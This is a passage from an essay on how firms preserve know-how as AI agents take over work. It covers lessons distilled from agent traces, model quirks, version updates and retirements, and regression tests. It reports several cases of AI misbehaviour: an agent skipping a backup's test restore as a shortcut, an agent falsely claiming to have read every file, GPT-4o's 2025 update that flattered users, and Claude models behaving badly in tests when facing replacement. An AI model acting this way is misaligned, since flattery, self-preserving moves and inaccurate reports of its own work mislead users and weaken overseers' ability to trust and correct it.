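Suppose a trainee earns 50,000 a year, takes up 10,000 worth of an experienced engineer's time and does routine work worth 45,000. The firm loses 15,000 in the first year, and accepts this because it expects to gain 20,000 later from having a trained engineer. Now suppose an agent can do the same routine work for 5,000. The trainee's work then saves the firm only 5,000, the first-year loss rises to 55,000, and the firm stops hiring trainees. To bring the loss back to 15,000, the trainee would have to accept a wage of 10,000, which few people can live on. The firm also cannot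 be sure of the later gain, because trained engineers may leave for a competitor.

Enrique Ide models the same problem for a whole economy. In his 2025 paper, automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately but leaves the next generation with fewer skills. He roughly estimates that this could lower long-run annual US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. AI assistants for people who missed their early training would make up for part of the loss. Both papers derive their results from assumptions about how people learn, so they explain why firms might let skills disappear but are not evidence that this has happened.

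### Lessons that agents write down

The counterargument to this claim of loss is that agents write down far more than people did. An agent starts each run with no memory of earlier runs, so anything it carries over must be written as text. Firms keep this text in instruction files, which the surrounding program adds to the model's input, or in a searchable store called agent memory. When the hospital secretary with the private checklist changes jobs, her safety check goes with her. If an agent had learned the same check, the hospital could read it, copy it to other departments and keep it when the staff changed.

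Software can now write these files from traces. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests one method on spreadsheet tasks. An agent first attempts 200 tasks with an initial instruction file, and a grader marks each run as a success or a failure. Copies of the same model then read the runs one at a time and propose changes to the file. For a successful run, the model looks for behaviour worth repeating. For a failed run, it compares the files the agent produced with the correct answer and checks whether its proposed fix would work. If it can't explain the failure, it proposes nothing.

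The model then merges the proposals in groups until one set of changes remains, keeping what many runs have in common and dropping whatever appears in only one. The agent uses the revised file on 200 new tasks. The table shows the share of these tasks that each of two agents solved, using a file based on its own runs.

| Instruction file | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
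| Written by a model from general knowledge | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| Written by people | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| People's file plus lessons from failed runs | 65.8% | 27.0% |
| People's file plus lessons from successful runs | 66.3% | 22.0% |
| People's file plus lessons from both | 69.8% | 29.7% |

For the larger model, lessons from successes helped as much as lessons from failures, and using both helped slightly more. This gives a little support to Hollnagel's idea that we can learn from ordinary successes, although a grader chose which runs counted as successes. But the lessons from successes transferred less well. When the larger model answered questions about tables instead of editing spreadsheets, lessons from successes lowered its score by about 10 percentage points, while lessons from failures raised it by nearly 2.

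In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep lessons in a searchable library instead of a single file. The library has four kinds of entry. A memory records how something in the environment behaves, a strategy describes what to choose in a given situation, a workflow lists the steps of a whole task, and a skill describes an operation that many tasks share. In one simulated household, an agent explored for fourteen steps before discovering that it could clean an object at the sink without turning on the tap. Without the library, the next agent would have to rediscover this.

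Over several rounds of practice, the library raised the success rate on the household tasks from 75.4% to 96.3% and the average score on an online shopping test from 45.1% to 61.3%. The higher figures come from the best round on each test, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. After the first round, the figures were 86.6% and 51.0%.

These large gains show that text distilled from runs can hold knowledge that improves later runs, which is evidence against the premise that nothing else preserves what people learn from doing the work. But the tests measure only whether the agent performs better. Nobody tested whether a person who read the files could do the work or would understand it better.

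### What the files leave out

Xerox had already tried to write down what its technicians knew. Orr remarked that whenever he told an audience about the technicians' stories, people automatically replied that somebody should collect them in a database. Xerox's French division and its research centre later developed one, called Eureka. Technicians submitted entries describing a problem, its cause and a solution, and experts checked them. Cox accepts that Eureka worked and saved the company a lot of money.

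But Cox argues that the database lacked much of what Orr had found. The entries covered technical faults but not how to handle customers. They applied to machines everywhere, so they could not include the history of a particular machine. The technicians' joint reasoning about a puzzling fault became one person's entry, approved by an expert. Technicians kept using their radios and valued them, which suggests that the database did not replace conversation.

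The methods for distilling lessons from traces select in much the same way, and for good reasons. Ni and colleagues discard changes that only one run supports. Zhu and colleagues reject observations that apply to only one instance of a task, because the next instance in their tests will be different. In a firm, the next instance often involves the same database, server and payroll department. If storage slows down on the first of the month, only one backup run in thirty would show it, so a method that keeps only common patterns might well drop that observation.

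Ni and colleagues' rule about unexplained failures also has a drawback. It sensibly keeps guesses out of the file, since models often blame the wrong step when they read a trace. But an unexplained failure may be the one an experienced engineer would most like to hear about, and the technicians told their stories when they could not explain a fault. A firm could keep a separate list of unexplained failures for people to read.

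Lessons from successful runs can also turn a shortcut into a rule. A model looking for behaviour worth repeating in the three successful backup runs that skipped the test restore might write "If storage is slow, skip the restore to save time". If storage is often slow, several runs will support the rule, and the merging step will keep it. Leveson fears this about learning from success, but here the agent would follow the shortcut every time it applied. Ni and colleagues do not report such a case, and their graded tasks would mostly catch a shortcut that spoiled the result. But they could miss this one, because skipping a test restore spoils the result only when the backup is bad.

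A rule without its history is also hard to interpret later. Sillito and Pope describe engineers at a large technology company who summed up an incident as "configuration is code", meaning roughly that people should change settings as carefully as they change a program. At a later lunch, the engineers could not agree on what the lesson implied. They then designed a tool to build it into everyone's work, but five years later nobody had started work on the tool. Sillito and Pope conclude that a firm has not necessarily learned a lesson just because a report contains it. An agent has one advantage here, because the program gives it the file every time.

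### Who can still judge the files

In the tests, a grader with the right answers checks whether a lesson helps, but a firm rarely has such a grader. A nightly backup, for example, counts as a success when the copying program reports no error, and the firm doesn't find out whether the copy is usable until somebody tries to restore it.

Zhu and colleagues score each entry by how often the agent succeeds when it uses that entry:

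score = (successes + 1) ÷ (uses + 2)

A new entry starts with a score of 0.5, and the program removes entries whose scores fall too low after enough uses. Suppose one lesson comes up only in difficult migrations, where it raises the agent's successes from 2 in 10 to 4 in 10. Its score is 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42. Another lesson is useless but comes up in easy jobs, where the agent succeeds 9 times out of 10 with or without it, so its score is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The program would remove the first lesson before the second, even though the first doubles the agent's success rate. Zhu and colleagues also keep separate scores for each type of task, but this helps only if the difficult jobs are a separate type.

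The hospital committee that saw a slip in 80% of its errors made the same mistake, and the same comparison would correct it. The firm can replay a sample of jobs with and without each lesson and keep the lessons that make a difference. As with the migration, the sample would have to include some damaged backups.

Replay can test the lessons in the file, but the firm needs a reader who knows the work to find the ones that are missing. The engineer would ask why the instructions don't mention payday, or object that the restore is the only reason anyone trusts the backup. Her successor could confirm that every line is consistent with the traces and still not notice the omission. The file is therefore most useful to people who already know the work and need it least, and the firm can examine it properly only while some of them are still there.

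Before an engineer leaves, a firm could have her review the file and interview her with Klein's method about two or three difficult nights. It could add her account to each rule, along with the run the lesson came from, so that later readers can see the circumstances in which the rule made sense. More than one reviewer would help, since the people Sillito and Pope interviewed said that different groups drew different lessons from the same incident. The file has to stay short enough for people to read. One engineer they interviewed thought that perhaps one incident report every two or three weeks was worth his time, and he had no way of knowing which one.

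An experienced engineer can tell whether an instruction is true, but to judge some instructions she also has to find out how a particular model responds to them. The human-written file of spreadsheet instructions raised the larger model's success rate by about 20 percentage points and halved the smaller model's.

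## Knowledge of a model's quirks and what a new version does to it

An engineer who uses the same model every day learns its quirks, the regularities in its behaviour that users come to know and work around. For example, she may know that "check the backup" makes her agent read the log, while "restore one file" makes it test the copy. She may also know that it often gets the time zone wrong in its reports, and that she has to check for herself whenever it claims to have read every file in a folder. Knowing these quirks is part of knowing how the work normally succeeds, but this knowledge loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model.

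### How people learn quirks

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes several quirks that engineers at Tursio found in the models behind the company's search product, which turns questions into database queries. GPT-4.1 was sensitive to wording. When a question asked how something had changed "over time", the model left out the instruction to sort the results unless the prompt explicitly required it. GPT-4.5-preview's typical error was to add remarks such as "could not find" that the software could not process. Other quirks concern tasks whose results need checking. Palcuie, for example, learned to distrust Claude when it blamed a shortage of servers.

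People learn a model's quirks mostly by trial and error. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically start with a short prompt, see what goes wrong and add an instruction. The prompt then contains the fix but not the incident that led to it. For example, Tursio's revised prompt tells the model to "infer implicit columns", but a new employee could not tell from this line which model had failed to do so, or whether the line is still needed.

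Some lines in a prompt are unnecessary because the model would do the same thing without them. Yang and colleagues compiled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and tested whether models met them when the prompt left them out. The models did so reliably, meaning at least 98% of the time, in 41% of cases. For requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the figure was 65%.

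The second figure also explains why people write down so few of their requirements. If a model opens every summary with the main point by default, users have no reason to ask for it and come to rely on a habit they have never noticed. Writing down every requirement isn't a good solution, because the models followed each instruction less well as the list grew.

### What changes between versions

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it did about as well as random guessing.

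A trick that users had learned also stopped working. In March, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June the same request made almost no difference, because the model answered immediately anyway. These models are old, but the example shows that a new version can make a user's knowledge wrong as well as incomplete.

More recent studies find that an update can improve a model overall and still break particular uses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It reports that Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgments that Qwen 2.5 had got right. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, but moving back would have lost 21.8% of the newer one's, so the upgrade was worthwhile. The loss also depended on the prompt.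 Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8% of the correct judgments with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

Knowing in advance which cases a new version will break would help engineers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several signals, including how confident the new model was in its answer. Each predicted failures on some kinds of task, but none did so on all of them.

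A new version of a model is more likely to lose a habit that the prompt never asked for. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell on 22.9% of the combinations of prompt and requirement. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common when the prompt did not state the requirement. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. A firm that had relied on skimmable reports without asking for them would have had no instruction to check the new version against.

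At Tursio, the old prompts passed all the tests on the original GPT-4 model, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. New prompts raised GPT-4.1 to 100%. The product handles thousands of questions a day, and if the tests resemble real use, a 2-point drop would produce about 20 new failures per thousand questions.

### What changes under the same name

A new model name tells users that something may have changed, but a provider can also change a model without renaming it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

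On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, having already released five major updates within a year. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers knew the earlier versions well enough to notice a change they could not measure, so their tacit knowledge was the best evidence available.

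Behaviour can change even when the model does not. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the software and hardware that run Claude made its replies worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, to servers set up for much longer texts. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

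Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it, but their reports were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. One fault had done little harm for months because a workaround for a different problem happened to hide it. The engineers removed the workaround when they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address. This resembles the web server incident in which broken updates had protected the site. A study of how the system normally worked might have revealed what the workaround was doing.

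Such episodes also make a model's quirks harder to learn. An engineer who saw her agent make careless mistakes that August might have concluded that Sonnet 4 was bad at long scripts, when the cause was a server fault. She might then have kept checking for the problem long after Anthropic had fixed it.

### How long a version lasts

How long a model stays available depends on where people use it. According to Elbalad's *Goodbye, GPT-5.5* (2026), an Arabic news report, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gives 14 October, just under 25 weeks later, as its retirement date from those three products. Firms that connect their own software to the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can keep using it.

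Models usually last longer on the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for most models but as little as two weeks for previews. It schedules the original GPT-5, from August 2025, to shut down on 11 December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 will retire on 30 November 2026, 61 weeks after the date in its name, 29 September 2025.

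Firms often switch models long before they have to, because a better one has come out. The earliest retirement dates that Anthropic lists for its four newest Opus models are six to nine weeks apart, which suggests that Anthropic released them at similar intervals. A firm that always moved to the newest Opus would therefore have changed models about every eight weeks.

Some users resist the change to a new model. OpenAI (2026) says that after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move important uses to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

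Other users don't react until the old model is gone. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code for changes that replaced a retired model and estimated that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Some of the affected applications may not have been in use, since fewer than half of the late changes were urgent repairs. But some failures were hard to notice. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" whenever it got an error from the missing model.

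Longer notice seems to help. After OpenAI gave one year's notice for one service, about 13% of the changes came late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Moving off the OpenAI service took more rewriting than changing models does, which may also have made people plan ahead. Experience with earlier retirements did not seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, the share of changes that came late was 73% the first time and 73% in later retirements.

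### What frequent versions cost

Suppose that it takes the engineer 8 weeks to learn a model's quirks, and that half of what she knows still applies to the next version. She then needs 4 weeks to learn each new version. The share of its lifetime during which she knows it well is:

1 − (weeks to learn a model × share that does not carry over) ÷ weeks the version lasts

| Version lasts | Weeks spent learning | Weeks of mature knowledge | Share |
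|---|---|---|---|
| 61 weeks | 4 | 57 | 93% |
| 26 weeks | 4 | 22 | 85% |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The result depends on two invented figures, the 8 weeks it takes to learn a version and the half of that knowledge that carries over to the next. Nobody seems to have measured either. If nothing carried over, the engineer would know a 26-week version well for 18 weeks (69% of the time) and would never know an 8-week version well. If three quarters carried over, she would know the 8-week version well for 6 weeks (75%). A firm that can't influence how often its provider releases models can still delay its own switch or help its staff learn the new version faster.

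The calculation treats knowledge as something the engineer either has or lacks, although she already knows a good deal after two weeks. It also assumes that she can learn every quirk in 8 weeks, but some quirks appear only under certain conditions. If her agent mishandles the slow storage on the first of the month, she has about six chances to notice during a 26-week version and at most two during an 8-week version. She may never learn such a quirk, however attentive she is.

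### Why a new version is unlike a new colleague

People also take their quirks with them when they leave. Staff on a ward may know that one of the doctors writes a 1 that looks like a 7, and this knowledge becomes useless when he moves to another hospital. But staff usually leave one at a time. In a team of six who each stay three years on average, someone leaves about every six months, and the other five still know one another's habits and can explain them to the newcomer.

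A new version replaces every copy of the model at once. If the six engineers use the same model, they all have to start relearning it on the same day, and none of them can help the others. Their old workarounds remain in the instruction files. Suppose the engineer had asked for the test restore in three different places because the old model often skipped it. A new model that follows instructions more literally might restore three files, or one file three times. Tursio had a problem of this kind. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warned that the model follows instructions more closely and makes fewer assumptions about unstated rules, so the old prompts failed partly because the model had improved.

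In some ways, a new model version is easier to get to know than a new colleague. Whatever one person discovers about it applies to every copy, so thousands of users can learn about it together and publish what they find, as OpenAI did in its guide. The firm can also try the new version on last month's jobs before it switches. A hospital has no published guide to a new doctor, and it can't have two doctors treat the same patients on the same night to compare them.

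### Tests as memory

The usual reply is that firms should keep what they know about a model in tests. After their migrations, Tursio's engineers put together 110 questions from real use. The hardest include some that had failed in earlier migrations. Firms can run such tests on every new version, even after the people who wrote them have left. Tests are probably the best way for a firm to remember a model's quirks, because they show whether an old lesson still applies.

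Few projects seem to do this. In Kim's data, 4.5% of the messages developers attached to their changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. The messages may leave out tests that exist, but only 11% of the changes themselves added a line that checks the result.

Tests cover only what somebody thought to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more tests than most of their customers, and both missed changes that people noticed. A firm's tests are particularly likely to omit the model's good habits that staff rely on without realizing it. If the engineer tests only whether the backup completes, a model that never tries a restore would pass. She needs a test with a damaged backup, and she has to run it many times on both versions, because a single skipped check could be chance.

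Firms also have to maintain their tests. OpenAI is closing its testing platform on 30 November 2026, along with its service for storing prompts, so customers have to move their tests elsewhere. If a test fails on a new model and nobody remembers why it exists, the firm may delete it.

### Pinned versions and better models

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends pinning versions, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model so that updates don't arrive unannounced. The firm can then test a new version before choosing when to switch. But pinning works only until the provider retires the model, and it doesn't protect against faults like those at Anthropic, because the firm still depends on the provider's servers. A firm could avoid losing its model by running an open-weight one on its own computers, if it is willing to do without later improvements.

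Newer models may have fewer quirks to learn. There is some support for this in Yang and colleagues' tests, where the reasoning model o3-mini met unstated requirements reliably more often than Llama 3.3 did. If a new model no longer needs a workaround, the firm loses nothing by forgetting it.

Rarer errors are harder to learn about. Suppose an engineer reads 40 of a model's runs closely before the next version arrives. If the model makes a certain mistake in one run out of 10, she will almost certainly see it. If it makes the mistake in one run out of 500, she has an 8% chance. A model with the rarer mistake is clearly better, but its users know less about how it fails and may have stopped looking. Many quirks aren't errors. A model that writes longer reports than its predecessor is neither better nor worse in general, but somebody may depend on the length.

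### Interviewing a model before it retires

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the files of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to write a report on each model when retiring it. For the report, staff will interview the model about its development, use and deployment, and record any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on these preferences. Its reasons for the policy include the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, and the fact that some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

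Anthropic piloted its retirement interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was generally neutral about being retired but asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more support to users who valued particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for users who have to switch. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said it wanted to keep sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users. The company cautions that interviews are imperfect, because a model's answers can depend on the context and on whether it believes the interview is genuine.

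Such an interview is unlikely to pass on much about quirks. Unlike a departing nurse, who can say which of her habits annoyed her colleagues, Opus 3 had no memories of its work, so Anthropic's staff told it about its deployment and how people had responded to it. Its account of its use therefore comes mainly from the interviewers. It could still suggest how it would handle a vague instruction, and its self-explanations have some predictive value, but anyone with access to the model can give it the instruction and observe the response.

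The preserved files are more useful for this reason, though mostly to Anthropic. When a provider shuts a model down, its customers can no longer replay the runs that used it. If the payroll incident were discovered a month after the shutdown, the engineer could read the trace but could not test whether a clearer warning in the file would have stopped the agent.

A firm would learn more about quirks by interviewing the model's users while the old version still runs. Anthropic's 60 days' notice before retiring a model is long enough to ask each engineer what she always checks, what she has stopped checking, which wordings she avoids and what has surprised her. The firm could then give both versions the same thirty jobs and keep the traces. If an engineer says she never writes "check the backup" because the old model only reads the log, running that instruction on both versions would show whether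 the new one does the same.
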